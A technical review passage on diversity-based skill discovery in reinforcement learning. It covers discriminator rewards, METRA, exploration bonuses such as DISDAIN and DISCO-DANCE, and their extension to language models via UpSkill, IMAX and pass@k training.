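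*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) uses several discriminators to avoid choosing a single feature. The robot is a Unitree A1 with 12 joints and 100 skills. One discriminator receives the body's linear and angular velocity, another the direction of gravity relative to the body, and a third the joint positions and velocities. The diversity reward is

(1/3)·Σ log qᵢ(z|oᵢ) − log p(z),

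where oᵢ is the group of observations that discriminator i receives.

This reduces the reward for standing still. Suppose all 100 skills hold different poses with the body level. A single discriminator that receives all the observations can identify each skill, which gives a reward of log 100, about 4.61. With three discriminators, only the one for the joints can identify the skills. The other two receive the same observations from every skill and can do no better than chance, so the total reward is 1.54.

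The researchers compared this arrangement with three single discriminators. They ran each skill for 20 seconds and split the range of each component of velocity and gravity direction into 50 intervals. They then calculated the average share of intervals that the skills reached.

| What the discriminator received | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and gravity direction | 49.6% |
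| All observations | 22.2% |
| All observations, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The single discriminator given all the observations produced the fastest rise in diversity reward and the lowest coverage. In most of the skills learned with it, the agent stood still in a different pose, as the arithmetic for poses predicts. A high diversity reward is therefore poor evidence of varied behaviour.

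The coverage measure somewhat favours the split version. It leaves out joint positions, so it doesn't count the poses that the single discriminator did find. The paper also gives only one figure per version and doesn't report how much results varied between runs. A person still chose the three groups, as well as penalties for bouncing, collisions and jerky movement. The paper lists reducing the reliance on expert knowledge as future work.

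### Paying for distance

Park and colleagues replaced mutual information with a Wasserstein measure, which grows with the distance between states. They define that distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Their method, METRA, learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, with the restriction that one step in the environment should move the point by at most 1. Each skill z is a direction on the map, and its reward for moving from state s to s′ is

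(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

Over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel and the total reward is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the distance travelled in direction z. Suppose two skills have opposite directions and an episode lasts 200 steps. A robot that takes one step in its skill's direction and then stands still earns at most 1, while a robot that keeps running can earn up to 200. Under the discriminator's reward, both robots would earn about log 2 per step.

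In tests on five simulated environments with eight seeds each, METRA's skills in most cases covered more ground than those of DIAYN and the other skill-learning methods. When the input was camera images, only METRA taught a quadruped and a humanoid to travel in different directions.

With distance measured in steps, the designer doesn't have to choose features, and the method works even for images, where pixel differences mean little. The designer's choices still matter, though. For the quadruped and the humanoid, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the robot could work out its location from the image. States that are many steps apart also don't always look different, so a slow walk across an empty room can count for more than a quick somersault.

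METRA also misses some kinds of behaviour. The map has few dimensions (two for the ant), so it tends to capture where the robot goes but not its leg poses. A skill that circles back to its starting point earns zero total reward, however distinctive the circle. METRA did find backflips and static postures when it used a discrete set of skills. Park and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding straight lines on the map may restrict diversity. They also note that distance on the map is the same in both directions, although falling into a pit takes less time than climbing out. The map has to use the shorter time, which could be too restrictive in environments with many such asymmetries.

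### Is it still mutual information?

Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information. They first point out that METRA's theory limits the map's movement at every step, but its training uses a single multiplier for all steps, which limits only the average. In a trained ant, the average squared movement was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, and individual steps varied around that average. Distances in the map are therefore not strictly bounded by the number of steps between states.

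They then show that METRA's objective for learning the map approximates a lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and a pair of consecutive states. With m = φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is the average of

m·z − log E[exp(m·z′)],

where z′ is a randomly drawn skill. When they trained METRA's map on this bound directly, the ant's coverage did not suffer.

But the paper's own method, CSF, fails on the ant unless the policy's reward leaves out the second term. A version with two skills, z = 1 and z = −1, suggests why. The table gives the reward for z = 1.

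| Movement m | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |

The second term brings back the maximum of log 2. CSF's skills are continuous directions, so its full reward has no fixed maximum, but it grows slowly. In two dimensions, it rises from about 2.1 to 3.2 as movement increases from 10 to 100.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the shortened reward as a lower bound on one mutual information minus another, a quantity called an information bottleneck. They can therefore still explain the method with information theory, but they concede Park and colleagues' main practical point, that mutual information alone is a poor reward for the policy.

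The exact formula also matters. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) with the output of a single network, or replaced the product m·z with a kernel, performance on the ant collapsed. Each version still estimates the same mutual information, so CSF's success probably depends on rewarding movement across a map, which maximizing mutual information alone doesn't require.

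## Does a discriminator reward make agents explore?

The diversity reward may not push skills into new states, because training relies on the discriminator's current estimate of the mutual information, and the discriminator has learned only from states the skills have already visited. There is still some reason to expect exploration, since mutual information is higher when predictable skills together spread over more states. DIAYN's success on sparse-reward tasks, with a controller choosing among its skills, seems to support this expectation.

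In a state that no skill has visited before, the discriminator can only guess which skill is running. The diversity reward is then close to zero, or negative if the guess is wrong, while a familiar state that identifies the skill gives a reward of almost log N. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues describe this problem in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* and call it *pessimistic exploration*.

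Suppose two of eight skills share a corner of a room. The discriminator gives each a probability of 0.5 there, so each earns a reward of log 4, or 1.39, per step. One of them could instead spend the last 150 of its 200 steps in an empty room next door.

| What the skill does | Probability in the new room | Reward over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shared corner | – | 277 |
| Moves, and the discriminator guesses evenly | 0.125 | 69 |
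| Moves, and the discriminator guesses wrongly | 0.02 | −206 |
| Moves, after the discriminator has learned the new room | 0.97 | 377 |

Moving to the new room yields the most reward in the long run. But the learning algorithm responds to the rewards the skill receives now, so it discourages the visits that would train the discriminator on that room.

Campos, Trott and colleagues had derived the same contrast a year earlier in *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020), for a discriminator with perfect estimates. They also found it in methods that predict the state from the skill instead of the skill from the state.

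When ten skills were trained in a maze whose rooms connect through narrow openings, most stayed in the room where they started, with either kind of method. The skills divided up the area that a policy with random weights could already reach, but did not enlarge it.

The discriminator does not penalise every new state, though, because a neural network also makes predictions for states outside its training data. When Campos and colleagues plotted the discriminator's output across the maze, each skill's region extended into rooms that no skill had entered. A skill could have earned its full reward there, but it already earned close to the maximum where it was, so moving would have added little. The skills in this maze may therefore have stayed put because the reward had levelled off, as well as because unfamiliar states gave less reward.

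### Rewarding disagreement

The discriminator may assign a low probability for two reasons. Several skills may use the same state, in which case the skills need to change, or the discriminator may lack data, in which case more visits would solve the problem. The diversity reward does not distinguish between these cases, and Strouse and colleagues set out to separate them.

Their method, DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), trains K discriminators from different random starting weights. It uses their average prediction to compute the ordinary diversity reward and adds a weighted bonus:

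bonus = H[(1/K)·Σ qᵢ(·|s)] − (1/K)·Σ H[qᵢ(·|s)].

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. With two skills and two discriminators, it works out as follows:

| State | Probability of skill 1, by discriminator | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, used by skill 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Familiar, shared by both skills | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
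| New | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The bonus estimates how much the discriminators would learn from the label of the skill that was running. It fades as they train on more data and their predictions converge, so it does not distort the final skills. But it depends on the discriminators making different predictions in new states. If both output 0.5 in an unfamiliar state, the bonus is zero there too.

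The first test used a grid of four connected rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in the top left corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach any one of 103 cells. The researchers trained 128 skills and gave the discriminators only the last state of each episode, as in VIC. They measured the effective number of skills, which is the exponential of the average diversity reward.

Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90. Using two discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly. The plotted averages cover only the best ten of 20 seeds, so they slightly overstate every method's performance.

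A much simpler bonus, 1/√n for ending an episode in a cell where the agent has ended n episodes, worked about as well as DISDAIN. The grid results therefore show that skills need some reward for entering new states, but they don't show that this reward has to come from the discriminators. Both bonuses also made learning slower and more variable.

Counting visits is impractical when the state is a screen image, so the comparison on 57 Atari games used random network distillation (RND), a common bonus for unfamiliar observations. Each agent had 64 skills lasting 20 steps, and DISDAIN used 40 discriminators. The comparison used three seeds per game.

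| Addition to the diversity reward | Games with more skills | Games with over 5 more | Games with over 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 of 57 | 18 | 6 |
| 40 discriminators, no bonus | 35 of 57 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 of 57 | 2 | 1 |

RND did so poorly that the best weight for its exploration bonus was approximately zero. Strouse and colleagues suggest that RND suits a fixed task reward, whereas the diversity reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. DISDAIN's bonus adjusts to those changes.

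In six games where a character moves around a map, learning more skills did not always lead agents to visit more positions. Within a single episode, DISDAIN clearly increased the number of positions visited in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but all the methods performed about the same in the other four games.

Strouse and colleagues made a smaller change, raising every negative diversity reward to zero, and found it generally helpful. With this change, a wrong guess by the discriminator in a new state earns the agent no less than one that rates all skills equally likely. They first justified the change as a tighter bound on mutual information, but later corrected this and now call it a heuristic. In the two-room example, it would raise the result of a wrong guess from −206 to 69, still far below the 277 for staying.

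### A bonus that runs out

In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) object that DISDAIN's bonus is "consumable". Suppose most skills stay in one corner of a maze and a few reach a new area. The discriminators soon learn the new area from these few, and the bonus there disappears before the other skills arrive. The path to the new area offers no bonus either, because it runs through familiar states. Skills that arrive later may even lose reward in the new area, since the discriminators now associate it with the skills that got there first.

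Their method, DISCO-DANCE, has one skill lead the others:

1. Run each skill to the end of its episode, then take random actions from there.
2. Find the end point of these random walks that lies farthest from its neighbours, and make the skill that led to it the *guide*.
3. Pick as *apprentices* the skills that the discriminator still recognises with a probability of 0.5 or less. If most skills are already recognisable, add new ones as copies of the guide.
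4. Penalise each apprentice for acting differently from the guide, using c·(1 − q(z|s))·KL(π_z ‖ π_guide), where c is a fixed weight.

The penalty pulls an apprentice along the guide's route even where the diversity reward is low. It weakens as the apprentice becomes easier to recognise and ends once the probability passes 0.5. The diversity reward then pushes the apprentice away from the guide.

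Kim and colleagues compared the method with several others, including UPSIDE. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) introduced UPSIDE for the same problem. UPSIDE builds a tree of skills. In each skill, the agent goes to a particular region and then explores the area around it, and new skills start where earlier ones end. The table gives the number of cells reached when each maze is divided into a 10-by-10 grid, averaged over ten seeds.

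| Method | Point, empty maze | Point, bottleneck maze | Ant, empty maze | Ant, U-shaped maze | Ant, Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 100 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 46.8 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 100 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| UPSIDE | 99.0 | 78.9 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 29.9 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 100 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 68.3 | 39.0 |

A moving point trained with DIAYN alone covered the whole empty maze, so the exploration problem appears only when walls or a complicated body make new places hard to reach. DISDAIN helped the point in all four mazes with walls but made almost no difference to the ant.

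These results don't establish that the bonus ran out, because the ant may not have had enough training to benefit from it. Kim and colleagues trained their own implementation of DISDAIN for at most 5 million steps, while by their account the original needed billions even on a grid. DISCO-DANCE can also add skills during training, an advantage unrelated to its guides, although adding skills to DIAYN and DISDAIN in the same way did not increase their coverage.

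In a separate comparison, the choice of diversity reward seemed to matter as much as the guide. LSD, which rewards distance instead of mutual information, reached 38.8 cells in the Π-shaped maze without a guide, about the same as DISCO-DANCE, and 45.8 with the guide added. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) also changes the objective, aiming for wide coverage as well as separable skills, and reports better exploration than earlier methods.

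The benefit of exploration bonuses also depends on the later task. Kim and colleagues trained skills for a half-cheetah and a quadruped, then fine-tuned the best skill on eight tasks such as running and flipping. The average score was 422 for training from scratch, 553 for DIAYN, 529 for DISDAIN and 655 for DISCO-DANCE. All three exploration bonuses they tried, including DISDAIN's, did slightly worse than plain DIAYN, which they attribute to the short training of 2 million steps.

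### Would perfect training solve the problem?

DISDAIN and DISCO-DANCE are both based on the idea that exploring would raise the objective, but that training fails to reach the policies that explore. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett instead work out which policies are best under the exact objective, with no learning involved.

One definition of exploration compares policies by the evidence they collect. The agent faces several possible worlds and doesn't know which is real. One policy explores at least as well as another if its record of actions and observations is enough to produce a convincing imitation of the other policy's record, whichever world is real. The imitation may involve random choices and may draw on a longer record than the one it imitates.

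The main example is a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or plays with a display of random digits. An agent that has inspected the machine can invent a convincing display record by generating random digits, but one that has only played with the display cannot reliably invent the inspection result, because a silent alarm might still ring later. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration, even though the display shows more variety.

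The example for DIAYN has two possible worlds, five states, three actions and two equally likely skills. From the starting state, the action READ leads to one of two reading states, depending on which world is real, so a single READ identifies the world. The actions LABEL 0 and LABEL 1 each lead to their own state, which is the same in both worlds. The agent cannot leave any of these four states.

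In the earlier example, the objective reaches its maximum of log 2 + α·log 3 only if the state identifies the skill perfectly and later actions are uniformly random. In any one world, READ always leads to the same state, so if both skills sometimes read, that state would not identify the skill. At the maximum, therefore, at most one skill can read, and since each skill runs half the time, the probability of reading is at most 1/2. It can also be zero, because one skill can choose LABEL 0 and the other LABEL 1.

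If both skills always read, every run would reveal which world is real, but the mutual information between state and skill would be zero. With DIAYN's usual α of 0.1, the objective would fall from 0.80 to 0.11. The effect of not reading can be measured by how well a record can imitate the result of READ in the less favourable world. The lowest possible error is (1 − s)/2, where s is the probability of reading. This error is zero for a policy that always reads, but between 1/4 and 1/2 for every optimal DIAYN pair.

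The flaw is in the objective. A better discriminator or longer training would not remove it, because the calculation already assumes exact probabilities and the best possible policies. DISDAIN's bonus might lead the agent to READ during training, but the bonus vanishes once the discriminators agree, leaving the original objective with the same optimal pairs as before.

The theorem has much weaker implications for DIAYN in practice. Viteri and colleagues make no claim about what SAC or a trained discriminator would learn. They evaluate a single run of a finished policy, in which the first action is irreversible, and exclude experience gathered during training. A simulated robot restarts thousands of times during training and may collect the missing evidence then.

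The number of skills also matters. With three skills in the same example, each must take a different first action to be perfectly recognisable, so one of them always reads. Running each skill once would then reveal which world is real, although a single skill chosen at random would read only a third of the time.

Other rewards also fail this test. In other small examples, the best policies for rewards based on visit counts, prediction error and empowerment miss available evidence. In another, the best policy for a reward that directly favours spreading over many states never takes the informative action. Covering many states is a different aim from learning about the world, and the mazes above measure only coverage.

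### Exploring before training the policies

Another approach separates exploration from the diversity reward. Campos and colleagues' method, EDL (Explore, Discover and Learn), first collects states from across the environment. It then trains a model that assigns each skill a region of those states, and finally trains a policy to reach the assigned regions. The last stage uses a fixed reward, so a skill can earn more reward by entering a place it has never visited.

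EDL spread its skills across a simple maze where the ordinary methods stayed on one side. It was also less sensitive to the starting point, because the collected states determined which regions the skills covered. But in the maze with narrow openings, the exploration stage failed, so the researchers had to supply states from the whole maze to test the other two stages. EDL can make use of good exploration, but it needs another algorithm to provide it.

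The same difficulty appears when policies have a task. Braun and colleagues tested DOMiNO, which maximises diversity while keeping every policy near the best return, on two robot manipulation tasks. In one, a robot gripper can take many routes to move a rod past a field of cylinders without touching them. DOMiNO trained ten policies that solved the task but used only a few of the routes. In the other, four policies push a cube as far as possible from the centre of a table. Some pushed it the same way and differed mainly in details such as how the cube was turned as it left the table.

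DOMiNO has no discriminator and instead rewards distance between average features. These results show that replacing the discriminator with a distance is not enough to ensure exploration, but they are not direct evidence about the penalty on unfamiliar states. A distance reward encourages a policy to exaggerate differences it already shows, but a policy that has never gone around the other side of a cylinder gets no signal that the route exists. Adding random noise to the actions helped only partly.

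Braun and colleagues address this by searching over whole movements before training any policies. They describe each movement as a smooth curve with a few control points, so there are far fewer numbers to adjust than in a neural network. An evolutionary algorithm varies the curves and favours those that differ from one another while still doing the task well. The policies then learn from both these recorded movements and their own new experience, still using DOMiNO's diversity reward.

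With this preparation, the ten policies found almost all the routes past the cylinders, and the four cube policies each pushed in a different direction. The method also had the highest measured diversity over five seeds, although its task returns varied widely between runs.

The diversity reward still contributed to diversity when the starting data was good. Cube policies trained on the same recorded movements with only the task reward earned slightly more return but became less diverse.

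## Does the method work for language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the question plus the text written so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its trajectory τ is the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, software can check answers, so developers often train models with a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

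When checking is automatic, a user can let the model try several times and keep any answer that passes. *Pass@1* is the probability that one attempt is correct, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

RLVR can raise pass@1 while making extra attempts almost useless. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@5 is 0.97. After training, it solves 70% of the problems every time and the rest never. Its pass@1 has risen to 0.7, but its pass@5 has fallen to 0.7 because each new attempt repeats the last one. The reward encourages this because a model that assigns 70% probability to "yes" being the correct answer maximizes its expected reward by always answering "yes".

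*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises experiments in which the original model's pass@k overtook the RLVR-trained model's as k grew. In *DISA* (2026), another language model rated how varied the tested model's strategies were across eight answers to each of 60 competition problems. It rated them most varied before reinforcement learning and much less varied after ordinary RLVR.

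This loss doesn't always occur. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on competitive programming raised pass@256 to about 0.73, from 0.57–0.59 at earlier stages of training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. But the proof assumes that training only shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't cover training that teaches the language model new ones.

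### A strategy number in the prompt

*UpSkill*, by Devan Shah, Owen Yang and colleagues at Princeton University, applies the index z to this problem. The team includes Eysenbach and Zheng, who worked on DIAYN and CSF. The training program draws z from 1 to N and puts a short prefix such as "Strategy 3" before the question. At first the prefix has almost no effect on the model's answers, but training adds a reward for text specific to its z. After training, a user who wants k attempts requests one answer from each of k strategies.

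UpSkill trains the model with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which has no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. All answers in a group share the same z, so the constant −log p(z), which was important for robots that can fall over, cancels out.

UpSkill also needs no discriminator. Since the program draws z independently of the question x, Bayes' rule gives

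p(τ|x,z)·p(z) = p(z|x,τ)·p(τ|x),

and therefore

log p(τ|x,z) − log p(τ|x) = log p(z|x,τ) − log p(z).

The right-hand side is the diversity reward, with the exact probability of z in place of a discriminator's estimate. This probability can't be computed exactly for a simulated robot, but a language model outputs the probability of every token it writes. The program can therefore compute the probability of one answer under each of the N prefixes and average them to get p(τ|x). If an answer is four times as likely under strategy 1 as under each of four others, the probability of strategy 1 given that answer is 0.5, and the reward is log 0.5 + log 5, or 0.92.

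### A reward that keeps adding up

In practice, UpSkill only approximates p(τ|x). For each token, it divides the probability under strategy z by the average probability under all N strategies, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results over the answer. The average weights all strategies equally at every token, whereas an exact calculation would give more weight to strategies that better fit the text so far.

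The equal weights define a different distribution over answers, m(τ|x), and the expected total becomes

I(τ;Z|x) + KL(p(τ|x) ‖ m(τ|x)).

The reward is therefore at least the mutual information and may be much larger. Suppose strategy 1 chooses token A over token B nine times in ten, strategy 2 does the reverse, and neither depends on the earlier text. The average reward is 0.37 nats per token, or about 37 nats over 100 tokens. The mutual information cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, and an observer knows which strategy is in use after a few tokens.

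The training records show the effect. With five strategies, mutual information cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, but in six of UpSkill's twelve runs on school mathematics problems, the diversity reward averaged between 3.37 and 8.05 over the last 100 steps. The highest figure is five times log 5, the maximum for five tokens. The reward for a correct answer is usually 1, so the diversity reward can easily outweigh it, and longer answers can receive more diversity reward because they contain more tokens. The diversity reward can also rise without an increase in mutual information.

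### A small arithmetic test

Shah and colleagues first trained a two-layer network on a puzzle in which it received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. For 2, 3 and 6, it could write 2 × 3, 6 ÷ 3 or 6 ÷ 2. There were five strategies.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| Task reward only | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Task reward and diversity reward | 0.390 | 0.897 |

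With the task reward alone, the network's output became almost deterministic, so five attempts solved no more puzzles than one. With the diversity reward, the strategies specialised in different operations, and one used only division and remainders. Compared with the task reward alone, five attempts together solved more puzzles, but a single attempt was half as likely to succeed.

A simpler alternative in the appendix did better. RLVR often includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and its original version, which discourages large changes, but the main puzzle runs did not use it. With a small penalty and no diversity reward, the same starting network reached a pass@5 of 0.927 to 0.944 and a pass@1 above 0.90. Adding the diversity reward to the penalty lowered pass@5 at every weight the researchers tried. It helped only a weaker starting network, where the best weight raised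 pass@5 by an average of 3 points.

### School mathematics

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. The researchers trained small add-on networks for three open models: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (1.5 billion). The table shows pass@1 and pass@5 in percent.

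| Model | Original | Task reward only | With diversity reward | Change in pass@5, task reward only | Change in pass@5, with diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-distilled | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 | +5.2 | −9.8 |

The Qwen result is encouraging because all three runs with the diversity reward beat both runs without it, and pass@1 also improved. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can change its reasoning on a word problem and still reach the same answer, whereas changing one token of a three-token puzzle solution usually makes it wrong.

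Llama trained with the diversity reward scores 0.8 points higher on pass@5 than the best run without it, a difference of four questions out of 500, but 6.2 points lower on pass@1. The paper's summary nevertheless reports gains of about 3% for both models with no loss in pass@1. That figure comes from averaging over runs, and one of Llama's two runs without the reward finished below the original model.

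The table shows the best of the runs the researchers counted as successful. A run qualified if correctness improved during training and, for runs that used the diversity reward, that reward rose above zero. With the diversity reward, three of Qwen's four runs qualified, as did one of four for each of the other models. The researchers picked the best run by its score on the test questions, which biases every entry upward.

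Many of the excluded runs had collapsed. The model learned to produce a different kind of gibberish for each strategy, which made z easy to recognise and the answers useless. In the last 100 steps of one Llama run, 1% of the answers were correct. The R1-distilled model sometimes repeated the same word endlessly.

Even successful strategies may differ only on the surface. One Qwen model answered in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax, depending on z. In one Llama model, one strategy gave clean steps, another restated the problem first and a third explained at great length, and each was right about 75 to 79% of the time. Another was chaotic and right 55% of the time. In an example the paper highlights, two strategies solve a laundry problem with the same three calculations, although one writes out equations. This resembles the robots that held different poses without going anywhere.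 A variant that rewarded differences in meaning, measured on a numerical representation of each answer, made training unstable.

The diversity reward still helped beyond the task reward. Most of the improvement in pass@5 came within about 250 steps, when the model abruptly learned to make its strategies recognisable. Qwen reached a pass@5 of 91.2% with the diversity reward alone, without any information about which answers were correct, although the researchers had to stop that run before it collapsed. But on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the models trained on GSM8K gained nothing from the diversity reward, and Llama's pass@5 fell from 72.6% to 68.3%.

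Raising the number of strategies to 10 or 20 did not improve pass@k. Shah and colleagues suggest that many GSM8K problems have only one or two broad solutions, so the extra strategies were redundant or unhelpful.

### What the theorem needs

*UpSkill* also contains a theorem that links pass@k to mutual information. An example with two strategies illustrates the idea. Suppose the original model solves a problem with probability 0.5, so two attempts both fail 25% of the time. If the model is split into one strategy that succeeds with probability 0.9 and another that succeeds with probability 0.1, the average is unchanged, but trying each once fails only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, and pass@2 rises from 0.75 to 0.91. For a fixed average, the product of the failure rates is largest when they are equal, so unequal success rates lower the chance that every attempt fails.

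The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The strategies, averaged together, produce exactly the same distribution of answers as the original model.
- The more a strategy's answers differ from the original model's, the more its success rate differs. The gap in success rate is at least η times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of answers.

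Let G be the share of the original model's failures that the strategies eliminate, which is the gain in pass@k divided by 1 − pass@k. With I for the mutual information and u for the highest success rate of any strategy,

1 − exp(−k·η²·I²/(2φ²)) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−k·I/(4(1 − u)²)),

where φ = k·log k/(k − 1).

The upper bound is informative when the mutual information I is small. With u = 0.5 and I = 0.01 nats, five strategies can eliminate at most 5% of the failures. The lower bound depends heavily on η. Five perfectly distinguishable strategies eliminate at least 33% of the failures if η is 0.5, but at least 1.6% if η is 0.1.

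If one strategy answers in English and the other in Spanish, and both are equally accurate, mutual information is at its maximum but pass@k doesn't change. The second assumption excludes this case by requiring η to be positive, so it also excludes the surface differences that appeared in the experiments.

The first assumption also fails in the main experiment, because it implies that pass@1 stays the same, and Qwen's rose by 11 points. Runs with the diversity reward, a strong KL penalty and no task reward fit the assumption more closely. In those runs, pass@1 stayed within 2 points of the original, and pass@5 rose by 4.0 points for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 0.8 for the R1-distilled model. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) pursues the same condition more directly, by splitting a model into strategies while preserving its overall distribution of answers.

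### Bringing the discriminator back

Of these methods, IMAX is the most similar to DIAYN. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) builds it around a learned classifier. IMAX leaves the language model itself unchanged and trains a pool of *soft prefixes*, which are lists of numbers that enter the model where the words of a prompt would go. Their starting values come from written instructions, such as to set up equations or to divide the problem into cases, so unlike DIAYN's skills, the prefixes begin with different meanings.

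The classifier reads the question and the complete answer, without the prefix, and guesses which prefix produced it. The reward is

R + 0.01·log q(z|x,τ),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With two prefixes, the difference between a chance-level guess and perfect recognition is worth only 0.007. In standard GRPO, however, even such a small reward can matter. If all the answers in a group are correct, the diversity reward is the only thing that distinguishes them, and GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies the difference.

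Xu and colleagues preferred a classifier to the form of the reward that UpSkill uses because calculating p(τ|x) exactly requires scoring each answer under many prefixes, which takes a lot of compute. Scoring the answer once with no prefix takes less, but the reward then compares the answer's probability with and without the prefix z, and no longer measures how much the prefixes differ from one another.

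They trained on competition mathematics problems and tested pass@4 on 500 similar ones. The table gives percentages, with standard errors of about 2 points.

| Model | Original | Prefixes, task reward only | Prefixes, with classifier reward | Whole model, task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 49.6 | 49.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.0 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.6 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 74.2 |

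The classifier reward added more than 10 points on the two smaller models but almost nothing on the largest, where training the whole model without a diversity reward worked better. Prefix training needs only a sixth to a third of the resources that training the whole model does, which may matter more to some users than a few extra points. Results on other tests were mixed. With DAPO, a different learning algorithm, the reward raised pass@4 for all three models on these 500 problems but lowered it for all three on AMC, another set of competition problems.

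*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) instead uses a classifier, trained in advance, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer gets a higher reward when fewer others in its group match it. The model isn't given an index, so it has none to signal through formatting, but a user also can't request a particular strategy after training.

In robotics, *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) returns to an index and a learned discriminator. It uses them to generate varied demonstrations for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Much like SMERL, it applies the diversity reward only to states in successful trajectories.

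### Numbered seeds on larger models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, tested numbered prompts on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including models that reason at length before answering. Their method, Info-GRPO, writes 16 answers per question. Eight come from the plain question and eight from the question plus a random "seed" number from 1 to 10. The added objective is

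α·H(answers without a seed) − H(answers with a seed),

which imitates mutual information written as a difference of entropies.

With α = 0.5, average accuracy across five mathematics tests was 0.2, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on the four models. On a programming test with one of the models, pass@8 rose from 50.2% to 52.0%. Users don't need the seeds after training, because the trained model answers the plain question.

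At α = 1, which weights the entropy terms as in mutual information, accuracy on one 30-problem competition was 52.5%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary GRPO and 62.1% for α = 0.5. Hu and colleagues blame the first entropy term. A model picks each token from about 150,000, nearly all of them wrong, and raising entropy shifts probability towards the wrong ones at every step of a long answer.

It's also unclear whether the seeds produce the gain by making the model try different strategies. The second term would reach its best value if all ten seeds led to the same confident answer, so the objective doesn't require different seeds to produce different answers. This is the "with z" against "without z" comparison that Xu and colleagues warn about. Answers did differ more between seeds than within them, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no test with one fixed seed, which would separate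 the effect of varying the seed from the effect of lowering entropy. Adding seeds without the entropy terms lowered one model's average accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%.

### Rewarding pass@k directly

If pass@k is the goal, a developer can also train on it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) maximises the expected best reward in a set of answers instead of the average, and reports that this preserves variety and solves more problems. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formula for one such method. If W of a group's n answers are wrong, the chance that k answers drawn from the group include a correct one is

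1 − C(W,k)/C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

With k = 4, the chance that four answers drawn from a set of eight include a correct one is 0.5 when one of the eight is correct, 0.99 when four are, and 1 when five are. After scaling, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.0 in the first case, 0.12 in the second and 0 in the third. Ordinary GRPO gives 2.6 and 1.0 in the first two cases, and still rewards correct answers in the third. Training on pass@k therefore reinforces correct answers little or not at all once four attempts are likely to include one, which leaves the remaining variety in place. It never rewards answers for being different from each other, so it doesn't encourage gibberish or switching languages, but it requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

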